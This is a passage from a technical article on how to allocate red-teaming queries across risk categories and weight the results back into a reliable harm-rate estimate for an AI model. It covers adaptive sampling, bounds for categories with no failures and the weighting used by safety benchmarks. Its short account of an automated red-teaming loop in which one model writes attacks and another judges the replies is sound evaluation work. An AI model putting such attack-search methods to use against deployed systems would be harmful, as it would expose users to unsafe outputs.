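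| Prior worth 10,000 queries with one failure | 0.0098% | 1 | 4,257 |
| One failure and one harmless response added | 0.50% | 5 | 8,401 |
| 95 percent upper bound | 1.5% | 9 | 9,006 |
| True rate | 0.01% | 1 | 4,282 |

If all failures count equally, D gets fewer queries under every assumption than the pilot has already used. With the severity weight, D's allocation differs by thousands of queries between assumptions, although the data are the same. The prior in the second row performs best only because it happens to match the true rate, and a team with a prior that accurate would have little need for a pilot.

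Another remedy is to move the allocation back towards a safe default. Cai and Rafi use an even split whenever an estimated standard deviation is zero. They also simulate rules that test whether the standard deviations differ, and rules that move the plug-in allocation part of the way towards an even split. They find that one of the second kind offers the best trade-off. For a red team, the natural default is proportional allocation. But in the example, a rule that returns to the default after any clean pilot would do so at least 98 percent of the time because of D, so the pilot would rarely affect the allocation.

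Yamin's method calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation, then chooses the allocation with the smallest worst-case loss over all the values in those intervals. With two groups, this is equivalent to using the midpoint of each interval in the Neyman formula. After a small pilot, the intervals are wide and the allocation stays near the even split, but as the pilot grows, the intervals narrow and the allocation approaches Neyman's. In the simulations, the method's average loss was never more than 0.09 percentage points above that of the default. With a pilot of 500, it achieved 47 percent of the possible gain in the stratified design, compared with 31 percent for the plug-in rule.

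Yamin recommends a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations out of a total of n. With a budget of 10,000 queries, that is about 464, or 116 in each of four strata. A pilot that small would miss every failure in B 31 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a stratum needs about 3/p_h queries for a 95 percent chance of at least one failure, which is 300 in B but 30,000 in D.

A team can also update the allocation after every query. The simplest algorithm of Carpentier and colleagues, who want to keep the error of the worst-estimated stratum small, begins with two queries in each stratum. It then repeatedly samples the stratum with the largest value of

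[σ̂_h² + 3√(ln(1/δ) / (2n_h))] / n_h

The numerator is an upper confidence bound on the variance, with δ set to n^(−5/2). It stays positive for a stratum with no failures, so the algorithm returns to that stratum. Even after 2,500 queries, the margin is 0.20, more than four times C's variance of 0.0475, so in the example the algorithm would keep all four strata within about 10 percent of an equal division. D would be well tested mostly because the bound is loose, rather than because of the results. Carpentier and colleagues also give a version with a tighter bound, which adapts faster when a stratum has a very small variance.

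### Drawing the variance at random

TS-Neyman, from June 2026, keeps testing uncertain strata without such a wide margin. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each unknown quantity before each choice and acts as if the draws were true. Morikawa and colleagues apply this to the exact whole-number method, which sends each query to the stratum where it lowers the variance most.

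After at least two queries in every stratum, the algorithm draws a variance σ̃_h² for each one from a distribution of values that fit its results so far. It then uses the drawn variances in the exact method's formula for the gain from one more query:

W_h² σ̃_h² / [n_h(n_h + 1)]

The next query goes to the stratum with the largest value. The algorithm updates that stratum's distribution with the result and draws again.

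The distribution includes a prior, which counts as ν₀ earlier observations with variance s₀². After n_h queries with sample variance v_h, the draws centre on roughly

[ν₀ s₀² + (n_h − 1) v_h] / (ν₀ + n_h − 1)

When a stratum has had no failures, v_h is zero, but the prior keeps the result above zero. With few queries the draws also vary widely, so a neglected stratum sometimes gets a large one. The possible gain in the other strata falls roughly as the inverse square of their sample sizes, so a neglected stratum always gets another query eventually. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the shares converge to Neyman allocation as the budget grows.

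They compared the algorithm with an oracle, an allocation that uses the true standard deviations. Their binary benchmark has five strata, ranging from 50,000 items with a 2 percent error rate to 1,000 items with a 35 percent error rate, and budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels. The other test replays real data from CivilComments, a collection of online comments, to estimate how often a fixed classifier mislabels them. Its five strata group the comments by the classifier's confidence, with error rates from 31.2 percent in the least confident group to 2.1 percent in the most confident.

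The table gives the range of mean squared errors across the budgets, with the oracle's set to 1. The greedy plug-in rule recalculates its estimates after every label but makes no random draws.

| Method | Binary benchmark | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Two-stage plug-in | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Greedy plug-in | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

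These are squared errors, so the two-stage rule's typical error on the binary benchmark was about two to six times the oracle's. Values below 1 are due to chance variation between simulation runs.

On CivilComments, the two-stage rule's squared error rose from 1.3 times the oracle's with 100 labels to 15.7 times with 2,000. The oracle's squared error should fall about 20-fold over that range, so the two-stage rule's error fell by only about 40 percent. When the pilot finds no failures in a stratum, the rule gives that stratum no more labels, and extra labels elsewhere cannot correct its estimate. With 2,000 labels, the oracle gave 703 to the least confident group, TS-Neyman gave it 695, and the greedy rule gave it 1,506.

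The plug-in rules fail so badly because the outcomes are yes-or-no. With an error rate of 2 percent, ten observations contain no errors 82 percent of the time. In a separate test with continuous outcomes, the greedy rule came within 2 percent of the oracle after a pilot of only five observations per stratum.

The lowest error rate in either test was about 2 percent, 200 times D's. The prior still has a large influence on D's allocation. If the team used a severity weight of 10,000 and a prior worth two observations with variance 0.25, and D produced no failures, its allocation would settle at about 4,400 queries. With a prior variance 100 times smaller, it would settle at about 1,300. Morikawa and colleagues found that changing the prior variance from 0.25 to 4 hardly affected accuracy, but in their test the data soon corrected the prior, whereas a stratum with no failures provides very little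 information to correct it.

They also acknowledge that an algorithm aimed at a single average can neglect groups that matter for safety but have low weight or low variance. They advise combining it with minimum quotas for each stratum, reporting sample sizes and uncertainty, and choosing subgroup measures in advance. The proofs assume that each result arrives before the algorithm chooses the next query, so a team that sends queries in large batches or waits days for expert grades would lose some of the benefit.

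### Learning the strata themselves

All these methods take the strata as given. *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning* (Morimoto, Goldin and Ho, 2025) proposes an algorithm, PartiBandits, that also learns how to divide the population. It uses half the labels to train a classifier that predicts the outcome from information available before labeling, choosing examples on which the candidate classifiers disagree. Examples with the same predicted outcome then form a stratum. The algorithm divides some of the remaining labels evenly among the strata and allocates the rest using an upper confidence bound on each stratum's standard deviation.

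If ν is the error rate of the best available classifier, the squared error of the estimate with N labels is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, at most

[ν + exp(−cN / ln N)] / N

where c is a positive constant. With simple random sampling, the numerator would be the full variance of the outcome. The saving is therefore large if the outcome is easy to predict and small if it isn't.

The guarantee assumes that the classifier's error approaches the best possible value almost exponentially fast as labels accumulate. This requires limits on how noisy the labels are and how complex the candidate classifiers can be. The guarantee also assumes that the analyst knows how the predictive information is distributed in the population.

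Morimoto and colleagues tested PartiBandits on US health records. They used postcode data to predict patients' race, kept only the patients in the top and bottom 5 percent of predicted probabilities, and estimated the share who were Black and had hypertension. PartiBandits was more accurate than simple random sampling with larger labeling budgets, but less accurate with few labels.

Red teaming does not meet the conditions under which the method saves labels. If the model fails on fewer than half the requests of every recognizable kind, the classifier with the fewest errors predicts "harmless" every time. In the example, this puts all requests in a single stratum, and the estimate uses only the 5,000 queries left for the second stage. Its standard error is 0.193 percentage points, compared with 0.136 for 10,000 queries drawn at random. Morimoto and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest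 penalizing missed failures more heavily than false alarms, which would let the classifier separate riskier requests from safer ones. The team would still need D as a separate category, because the learned strata group requests by predicted outcome and may mix weapons requests with others.

### How early results bias the estimate

A stratified estimate is correct on average if the team fixes the sample sizes in advance, but it may not be if early results influence them. Suppose the team raises B's sample to 1,862 queries if the pilot finds any failures and leaves it at 200 if the pilot finds none. The estimate of B's harm rate then averages 0.88 percent instead of the true 1 percent, which lowers the estimated overall rate by 0.03 points. This happens because the extra queries dilute the error when the pilot's rate is too high by chance, but the team doesn't send the queries that would correct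 the error when the pilot finds no failures by chance.

Morimoto and colleagues say that each stratum's average is unbiased if the stratum gets at least one sample. But B shows that the average can be biased when a stratum's own results determine its sample size. The bias is smaller in algorithms that never abandon a stratum, and Morikawa and colleagues prove that TS-Neyman's estimate converges to the true value as the budget grows.

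Carpentier and colleagues found a related distortion in the accuracy of adaptive estimates. They simulated an outcome equally likely to be 1 or −1, so its true average is zero. The sample variance is highest when the sample contains equal numbers of each, which is also when the sample average is correct. The algorithm therefore takes extra samples when the estimate is already good and too few when it is poor. With normally distributed outcomes, the sample average and sample variance are independent, so the problem disappears. Harm rates are calculated from yes-or-no outcomes, so tests on normally distributed data can make an adaptive method look better than it would be for a red team.

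A team can avoid the bias by leaving the pilot results out of the estimate and using them only for planning. In the example, this discards 8 percent of the budget and raises the standard error by about 4 percent. Alternatively, the team can combine the pilot and main averages using weights chosen in advance, such as 10 and 90 percent. Each average is unbiased regardless of how many queries the main stage has, so the combination is too. Both methods require at least one new query in every stratum.

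A floor fixed before the pilot also keeps the upper bound on D valid.

### Searching for failures

Many red teams adapt their tests to find as many failures as possible, which is a different goal from estimating a failure rate. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. One model writes a test, the target model responds, and another model judges the response. The system records the result and uses it to choose what to test next.

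CART (Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming) divides tests among 12 risk categories. It starts by covering each category once, and every fourth test draws on a stored benchmark case. For the other tests, it chooses the category by Thompson sampling. If a category has had n_r tests and f_r failures, the system draws a plausible failure rate from

Beta(f_r + 1, n_r − f_r + 1)

and tests the category with the largest draw. This distribution is wide for a category with few tests, so the system still explores, but it increasingly concentrates on categories where the target has failed.

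TS-Neyman draws variances and accounts for how little another query adds to a large sample. CART draws failure rates and makes no such adjustment, so it can keep returning to the same weak category. If a red team had sent 200 queries to each stratum in the example and found ten failures in C and none in D, CART's draw for D would exceed its draw for C only about once in 2,400 attempts. CART's draws also count every failure equally, although the model that writes the tests is given the risk scores of earlier tests, which reflect severity.

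Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on three collections of cases, with 1,000 to 3,200 tests per run. For every model with a baseline, CART found a higher failure rate and a higher average risk score than replaying the stored prompts unchanged. The gap was widest in tests of agents that use tools, where replaying the prompts found almost no failures. CART both chose the categories and rewrote the prompts, so these comparisons don't show how much the selection rule contributed.

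The resulting percentages can't serve as harm rates because they depend heavily on which model writes the tests. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested one target, Kimi K2.6, with all 49 combinations of seven test-writing models and seven judges. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1 to 77 percent, while replaying the stored prompts gave 0 to 5.5 percent. The choice of test writer accounted for 73.9 percent of the variation between combinations, and the choice of judge for 5.6 percent. The average failure rate was 57.8 percent when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and 12.7 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

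The paper states that its figures "are not estimates of failure prevalence in deployment". They are the results of a particular search, which by design runs more tests where failures are expected.

### Finding failures and measuring the rate in one campaign

A campaign can do both if the team knows how likely each query was to be sampled. Choosing categories adaptively is fairly harmless, because the queries within each category can still be random and the target weights correct for the category sizes. Choosing prompts within a category because they look likely to succeed is more serious, since it raises the category's measured harm rate in a way that target weights can't correct.

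Software testers have worked on this problem for years. *DeepSample* (2024), a comparison of sampling methods for testing neural networks, traces unequal selection probabilities back to reliability tests of conventional software. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) argues that when a network is very accurate, a representative sample wastes most of the labelling effort on correct answers, so it is better to oversample likely errors and adjust the estimate to compensate.

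Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, do this with a method called DeepEST. It selects inputs from a fixed pool of N, starting with one at random. For each later test, it searches for likely failures with probability 0.8 and picks at random from the remaining inputs with probability 0.2. The search favours inputs with warning signs, such as low confidence in the network's answer or a large distance from its training data. If m inputs are already in the sample, the probability of selecting input i next is

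q_i = 0.8 × (input i's share of the search weights) + 0.2 / (N − m)

After each test, with y_i equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the method estimates the failure rate as

z = (failures already found + y_i / q_i) / N

Dividing by q_i makes the estimate correct on average. Each remaining input is selected with probability q_i and contributes y_i/q_i if selected, so its expected contribution is y_i. The expected value of the second term is therefore the number of failures left in the pool, and adding the failures already found gives the total. This holds at every step, even though earlier results influence the probabilities. The final estimate is the average over all the steps.

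Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five combinations of image classifier and image collection. They drew samples of 200 images from pools of 10,000 and repeated each test 30 times. The table compares simple random sampling with two versions of DeepEST, one that searches by the network's confidence alone and one that combines confidence with distance from the training data.

| Classifier and images | True failure rate | Failures found: random | Failures found: confidence | Failures found: combined | Squared error: confidence (random = 1) | Squared error: combined (random = 1) |
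|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 0.95% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 1.3% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.58 | 0.06 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 6.4% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.24 | 1.97 |
| CN12, CIFAR10 | 19% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.58 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR100 | 30% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.34 | 1.45 |

The paper's main claim is that DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times more failures with similar precision, but the detailed results are more mixed. The confidence version found 2.3 to 23.5 times as many failures as random sampling, but its estimate of the failure rate was less accurate in all five cases. The combined version found fewer failures, but its estimate was more accurate than random sampling's in three cases, including the two with the rarest failures.

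Unexpected failures explain much of the lost accuracy. An image with no search weight has a selection probability of about 0.2/10,000. If it is selected and the network gets it wrong, that failure raises the final estimate by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with half a point in a random sample of 200. Making 20 percent of the picks at random limits this damage. Without random picks, the method could never find failures that carry no warning sign, and the estimate would be too low.

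To apply DeepEST, a red team would need a pool of prompts that represents the target population and some signal of which prompts are likely to succeed, such as a smaller model's responses. It could then record q_i for every query and use inverse-probability weights. This wouldn't work with a system like CART, which writes new prompts as it goes, because nobody knows how likely those prompts are to appear in a random sample of user requests.

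For prompts like these, the practical choice is to split the budget. Suppose the red team reserves 2,995 queries for D's floor and 1,000 for an adaptive search in any category. The remaining 6,005 queries give a standard error of 0.172 percentage points for the overall rate, compared with 0.160 without the search. The team reports failures from the search separately and excludes them from both the overall rate and D's upper bound. If the search finds a weapons request that the model answers, while all 2,995 random queries produce no failures, then the model rarely fails on typical weapons requests but a determined attacker can still get an answer.

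## How are the results weighted back together?

The red team multiplies each category's harm rate by its target weight and adds up the results. Dividing all the failures by all the queries gives the wrong overall rate if some categories received more than their share of queries. For example, the floor design sends 5,140 queries to A, 1,305 to B, 560 to C and 2,995 to D, and should produce about 144 failures. That is a raw rate of 1.44 percent, but the true overall rate is 1.895 percent.

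The raw rate changes with the allocation even when the model stays the same. It would be about 2.05 percent under Neyman allocation, 2.00 percent under equal allocation and 0.04 percent under equal relative precision, which sends 98 percent of the queries to the category where the model almost never fails. A change in allocation can also make an improved model look worse. Suppose a new version fails 10 percent less often in every category. If the team tested the old version with the floor design and the new one with equal allocation, the raw rate would rise from 1.44 to 1.80 percent.

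*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, shows the same effect in capability scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47 percent of 1,257 coding questions correctly and about 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives a score of about 78 percent, because there are about five times as many reasoning questions. Weighting the two categories equally gives about 66 percent.

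### Weighting each query by its chance of selection

Survey statisticians often make this correction by weighting individual results. If the population contains N requests, stratum h contains N × W_h of them. When the team tests n_h of these at random, each has a probability of selection of

π_h = n_h / (N × W_h)

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, divides each result by this probability. With y_i equal to 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

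p̂ = (1/N) × sum of y_i / π_i

A request with a 1 in 500 chance of selection therefore stands for 500 requests. Substituting the formula for π_h gives each request in stratum h a weight of W_h/n_h. The weighted results then add up to the sum of W_h p̂_h over the strata, which is the same stratified estimate as before.

| Stratum | Queries | Expected failures | Weight per query (average = 1) | Effect of one failure on the overall rate (points) |
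|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday abusive content | 5,140 | 102.8 | 1.36 | 0.014 |
| B: fraud and cyber misuse | 1,305 | 13.1 | 1.92 | 0.019 |
| C: self-harm | 560 | 28.0 | 0.88 | 0.009 |
| D: mass-casualty weapons | 2,995 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.00003 |

One failure in B changes the overall rate nearly 600 times as much as one in D, which is another reason to report D separately.

The weights W_h/n_h always add up to 1 when the team fixes the number of queries in each stratum, but not when it picks the category of each query at random. If it picks categories with probabilities equal to the floor design's shares, the sum of the weights typically varies by about 0.7 percent from one test to the next. This variation affects the plain estimator, whose standard error is 0.16 percentage points for the share of harmful responses but 0.70 points for the share of harmless ones. The two estimates also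 may not add up to 100 percent.

The self-normalised estimator fixes this by dividing the weighted sum of the results by the sum of the weights. The two shares then add up to 100 percent, and each has a standard error of 0.16 points. The division introduces a slight bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Hait uses inverse-probability weights for tests that change the allocation as results arrive. If an algorithm chooses category h for the next query with probability π_t(h), the result gets a weight of W_h/π_t(h), even if the probability later changes. As with DeepEST, this keeps the estimate correct on average.

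This requires every category with a positive target weight to have some chance of selection at every step. An algorithm that always picks the category with the highest score doesn't meet this condition. The chances also shouldn't be too small, because small chances produce large weights. Hait notes that a very large weight can widen a confidence interval that has to remain valid throughout the test.

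### Sorting queries into categories after the test

Sometimes a team learns the category of a query only after running it, for example when hired attackers write whatever they like and a reviewer sorts the prompts later. Post-stratification applies the usual formula, the sum of W_h p̂_h, to these categories. The target weights W_h have to come from outside the sample, because weighting each category by its share of the sample would give the raw rate.

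Suppose the attackers write 4,000 prompts in A, 3,000 in B, 2,900 in C and 100 in D. The raw rate would be about 2.55 percent, because C is heavily overrepresented. Post-stratification brings the expected estimate back to 1.895 percent, with a standard error of 0.163 points. This works only if the prompts in each category resemble the target population's requests, because target weights can't correct for harder prompts.

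With a random sample from the population, the category counts vary only by chance, and the variance of the post-stratified estimate is approximately

(1/n) × sum of W_h σ_h² + (1/n²) × sum of (1 − W_h) σ_h²

The first sum is the variance under proportional allocation, and the second is the variance added by letting the counts vary randomly. With 10,000 queries, the second sum is only 0.03 percent of the variance. Sorting the queries afterwards therefore estimates the overall rate almost as precisely as fixing the proportions beforehand, but it can't guarantee D a useful number of queries.

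A small category may get no queries. A random sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of including none from D, which would leave the formula without a harm rate for that category. The team could merge D with another category, which assumes that the two have the same harm rate. It could also drop D and rescale the other weights, but the result would describe a population without weapons requests.

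It is more honest to report a range. D's harm rate must lie between 0 and 100 percent, so with a weight of 0.001 it can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. If D had a weight of 0.05, the range would be five percentage points wide, and the team would need more data.

The categories used for weighting should describe the prompts, not the responses. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on MLCommons' safety benchmark, acknowledges that a prompt about defamation can lead to a response that helps with a crime, and that its hazard scores count this as a defamation failure. Moving the failure to the crime category would count it against prompts that didn't produce it and distort both categories' failure rates. A team can avoid this by weighting the results by prompt category and separately recording the kinds of harm in each response.

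### Applying the same results to another population

Because the target weights enter only at the end, a team can reuse the same results for another population. Suppose a company wants to offer the model to security researchers and expects weights of 0.30, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05 for A, B, C and D. The expected harm rate is

0.30 × 2% + 0.45 × 1% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.05 × 0.01% = 2.05%

This requires no new queries, but the standard error rises from 0.16 to 0.23 points. C now accounts for 64 percent of the variance because its weight has quadrupled while its query count is still only 560. If the team had planned for these weights and kept D's floor, it would have sent about 2,340 queries to C, and the standard error would have been 0.156 points.

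The floor in D also makes the results easier to reuse. With 2,995 clean queries, D's upper bound is 0.1 percent, so even with a new weight of 0.05, D could add only about 0.005 points to the overall rate. Under Neyman allocation, D gets a single query and its upper bound is 95 percent, so at the same weight it could add as much as 4.75 points, more than twice the estimated rate. A team that expects to reuse its results should therefore keep a reasonable number of queries in every category, including those that hardly matter for the current target.

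### Effective sample size

Unequal weights usually waste some of the sample. In *Survey Sampling* (1965), the statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted queries that would carry the same information:

n_eff = (sum of w_i)² / (sum of w_i²)

Here w_i is the weight of query i. For a stratified sample, the effective sample size equals 1 divided by the sum of W_h²/n_h. Under the floor design, the 10,000 queries have an effective sample size of about 6,780, mainly because the 2,995 queries in D have almost no weight.

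Kish's formula uses only the weights. It assumes that results vary equally in every stratum and ignores the benefit of stratifying. The table compares its result with the size of a simple random sample that would have the same standard error.

| Allocation of 10,000 queries | Kish's effective sample size | Random sample with the same standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10,000 | 10,040 |
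| Neyman | 9,580 | 10,420 |
| Floor for D | 6,780 | 7,300 |
| Equal relative precision | 91 | 88 |

Kish's effective sample size is lower under Neyman allocation than under proportional allocation, even though Neyman allocation gives a more accurate estimate. The formula counts unequal weights as a loss, but Neyman allocation produces them by design. Hait therefore recommends using effective sample size to examine weighted data a team has already collected, but not to design a test.

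The measure also applies to only one estimate. The floor design's figure of 6,780 applies to the overall rate and does not reflect the tighter bound on D.

### Intervals when some categories have no failures

If the red team sees 103 failures in A, 13 in B, 28 in C and none in D, the estimate is 1.90 percent. The normal approximation, the usual calculation from standard errors, gives a one-sided upper bound of 2.16 percent. This approximation treats D's rate as exactly zero, as it does for any category with no observed failures.

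The mistake is small here and easy to fix. The team can allow a 4 percent chance of error for A, B and C together and 1 percent for D, then multiply D's upper bound by D's weight and add the result to the bound for the others. This gives a combined upper bound of 2.18 percent.

The mistake is serious when the clean strata have substantial weight. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024), in *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean*, give an example with two identical strata in which 99 percent of the values are about 0.505 and 1 percent are zero, so the true average is 0.5. They use the standard t-test for stratified samples to test the true hypothesis that the average is at most 0.5. With 50 draws from each stratum, there is a 37 percent chance of drawing no zeros. Every sampled value is then the same, so the standard error is zero and the test rejects the hypothesis, which means that a test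 with a stated error rate of 5 percent is wrong at least 37 percent of the time.

A safer method calculates an upper bound for each stratum, corrects for having several bounds, and adds them using the target weights. With the results above, the overall bound is about 2.6 percent, so the red team could not show that the overall rate is below the 2.5 percent limit in the earlier release decision. The normal approximation, by contrast, puts the rate well below that limit.

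This method allows for the worst case in every stratum at once and, as Spertus and colleagues point out, also requires strong evidence from each stratum on its own. Its advantage is that the team can combine the stratum bounds with any weights, even ones it chooses after seeing the results, because all the bounds hold at once. With the security researchers' weights, the bounds add up to about 3.1 percent. A normal approximation would give 2.4 percent if the team had chosen those weights beforehand.

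For a single total, it is better to find which combinations of stratum rates are compatible with the results. Suppose a much safer model has no failures in any stratum under the floor design. The normal approximation gives an upper bound of zero, while the corrected stratum bounds add up to 0.18 percent. That sum is higher than it needs to be, because a test with no failures would be extremely unlikely if the rates in all four strata were at their bounds.

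The chance of a clean test is the product of (1 − p_h)^n_h over the strata. The overall bound is the largest weighted total for which this product is at least 5 percent. Failures are easiest to miss in B, which has the most weight per query, so the worst case puts all the risk there. B's rate could be as high as 0.23 percent. With a weight of 0.25, that gives an overall bound of 0.057 percent, less than a third of the sum.

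Spertus and colleagues extend this reasoning to tests in which the team looks at results as they arrive. They use the betting method that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed for averages of bounded quantities. It works like the earlier bets on model updates. To test whether a stratum's harm rate is as high as m, the tester multiplies the wealth after each query by

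1 + λ(m − y)

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the result is known. As before, the tester starts with a wealth of 1 and rejects m if it reaches 20.

The largest allowed bet is λ = 1/(1 − m), which multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m) after each harmless response. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the wealth reaches 20 after 2,995 clean queries, the same number as in the calculation for a clean run. But a single failure reduces the wealth to zero. With a bet half as large, a failure only halves the wealth, but rejecting the same rate takes about 5,990 clean queries.

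To test an overall rate, Spertus and colleagues consider every combination of stratum rates that would produce it. For each combination, they bet in every stratum and multiply the wealths, which is valid because the samples are independent. They reject the overall rate only if they reject every combination. With four strata, a wealth of 2.1 in each is enough to reject a combination, since 2.1 to the fourth power is about 20. With separate corrected bounds, the wealth in each stratum would have to reach 78.

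They tested the method on simulated election audits, which check samples of paper ballots to confirm the reported winner. It usually needed fewer ballots than the older method of adding up stratum bounds, even though they favoured the older method by leaving out the correction for multiple bounds. The new method's advantage largely disappeared when the bets did not depend on the rates under test.

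The main drawback is computation. In one set of audits with two strata of 200 ballots, the method divided the possible combinations into groups and used one betting strategy for each group. Increasing the number of groups from 1 to 500 reduced the ballots needed from all 400 to about 55 on average, but raised the computing time from 0.3 to 99 seconds. That is still a small burden compared with expert grading, but the calculation becomes much harder with more strata. Spertus and colleagues describe simpler strategies that work for about 16 strata, and one that works for any number.

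*The Shortest Confidence Interval for the Weighted Sum of Two Binomial Proportions* (Jaworski and Zieliński, 2019) averages over all pairs of unknown stratum rates that give the same total, instead of guarding against the worst pair. In its example, with 20 and 30 trials and an estimated total of 3 percent, the interval runs from 0.1 to 9.7 percent and is 10 percent shorter than the standard one.

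The method keeps its stated confidence by adding a random number to the calculation, so two analysts with the same data can get different intervals. Averaging is also a weak basis for a safety claim, because the interval may be reliable for the average pair of rates but less reliable for the model's actual pair.

*Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (Turner and Grünwald, 2023) compares two groups within each stratum, as a red team might compare two versions of a model. It combines the evidence from the strata either by multiplying it, which works less well when some strata provide none, or by taking a weighted average that shifts towards the strata with the strongest evidence. In one simulation, the true differences between the groups were 5, 40 and −60 percentage points in three strata. Every method that used the strata detected a difference more often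 than a test on the pooled data, in which the differences largely cancel.

Turner and Grünwald also let the bets in one stratum depend on results from the others. This reduces the data the test needs when the strata are similar. If they aren't, the bets are poorly chosen and the test needs more data, but its guarantee still holds.

### Borrowing information from other categories

Hierarchical models also share information between categories, but they use it in the estimates themselves. *HiBayES* models the number of correct answers in category h as binomial with rate p_h, and the log-odds of the rates, ln(p_h/(1 − p_h)), as draws from a shared normal distribution. It estimates both the individual rates and the centre of the shared distribution from the data. Under this approach, called partial pooling, the estimate for a category with few results moves towards that centre, while the estimate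 for a category with many results stays close to its own average.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for expensive evaluations with fewer than about 20 results per category, where the usual standard errors are unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a toolkit for small evaluations, uses conventional confidence intervals but also calls Bayesian methods attractive for small samples.

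The method suits a set of similar categories, such as the same kind of fraud request in 20 languages. It is risky for D, because it assumes weapons requests resemble requests in the other categories. The team would be making this assumption if it fitted a normal distribution to the log-odds of the true harm rates in A, B and C and used it as the prior for D.

| Results in D | D's own failure rate | Estimate after borrowing |
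|---|---|---|
| No failures in 10 queries | 0% | about 2.4% |
| 3 failures in 10 queries | 30% | about 10% |
| No failures in 2,995 queries | 0% | about 0.14% |

The second row is the most dangerous case. Three failures in ten weapons requests is alarming, but the model treats much of this rate as chance because failures are rare in the other categories. In the last row, borrowing from the other categories raises the 95 percent upper limit for D from 0.10 percent, based on D's results alone, to about 0.25 percent.

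The example settings in *HiBayES* would pull D even further towards the others. They assume that the log-odds of different domains differ by only about 0.1, so if the shared rate were 2 percent, most categories would lie between about 1.8 and 2.2 percent. They also centre the overall score on 50 percent. The example had thousands of results per domain, which easily outweighed these assumptions, but ten weapons queries would not. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the assumptions before fitting a model, which should reveal the problem.

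Tam advises statistical offices to publish the model's specification and the direct estimates alongside any model-based estimates. A red team could do the same for its common categories and leave D out of the model.

A hierarchical model also doesn't automatically give the overall rate the team wants. In *HiBayES*, the overall estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies midway between its estimates for coding and reasoning, which amounts to weighting the two equally. In the red team's example, averaging the four true rates on the log-odds scale gives about 0.6 percent, less than a third of the overall harm rate. To get the right total, the team has to multiply the model's estimate of each p_h by W_h and add up the results.

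Luettgau and colleagues accept that averaging each domain separately could correct the imbalance between domains, but say it doesn't give a reliable standard error. The stratified variance formula does give one when every stratum has a fair number of failures, so imbalance alone is not a reason to use a hierarchical model.

### How published benchmarks combine categories

The official AILuminate test has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories, and a system's overall score is the share of its responses that are unsafe. Because the categories are equal in size, each counts for one twelfth of the score. Indiscriminate weapons have the same weight as defamation or unqualified financial advice. Equal weighting is a reasonable convention for comparing systems, but it doesn't reflect the requests that any particular service receives.

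The top overall grade, "Excellent", allows at most 0.1 percent unsafe responses, or 12 out of 12,000. If all 12 were answers to weapons prompts, the system would fail on 1.2 percent of those prompts and still be graded "Excellent" overall. The separate hazard grades would show this, but they are based on smaller samples. One unsafe response in 1,000 meets the 0.1 percent limit for a hazard, even though the upper bound on the true rate is 0.47 percent.

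The other grades compare a system with a reference built from the two best-scoring systems among those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is graded "Good" if its rate of unsafe responses is between half and one and a half times the reference's. If the reference gave four unsafe responses in a category, a system with the same true rate would have about a 45 percent chance of getting a grade other than "Good" by luck.

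AILuminate has since grown into a family of tests. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports a total of 59,624 prompts and 109 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models were rated "Very Good" or "Good" in normal use, but models' defences weaken under deliberate attack.

Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark averages five tests with equal weight, so good results on some tests can make up for poor refusal of harmful requests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results from November 2025, on a scale where 1 is best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but averaged 0.91 across all five tests. Grok-4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench and averaged 0.84. Both models scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests, which include one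 for social bias and one for whether models refuse safe requests.

The choice of weights can also change which model ranks first. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives scores for four risk areas, and each overall score matches the unweighted average of those four scores.

| Risk area | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 0.98 | 0.81 |
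| Content safety risks | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Societal risks | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.90 |

GPT-5 leads when all four areas count equally. If content safety had more than half the weight and the other three shared the rest equally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would lead. Readers can check this only because the benchmark publishes each area's score. To calculate the standard error for their own weights, they would also need the number of prompts in each area.

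## How do related prompts and grading errors change the numbers?

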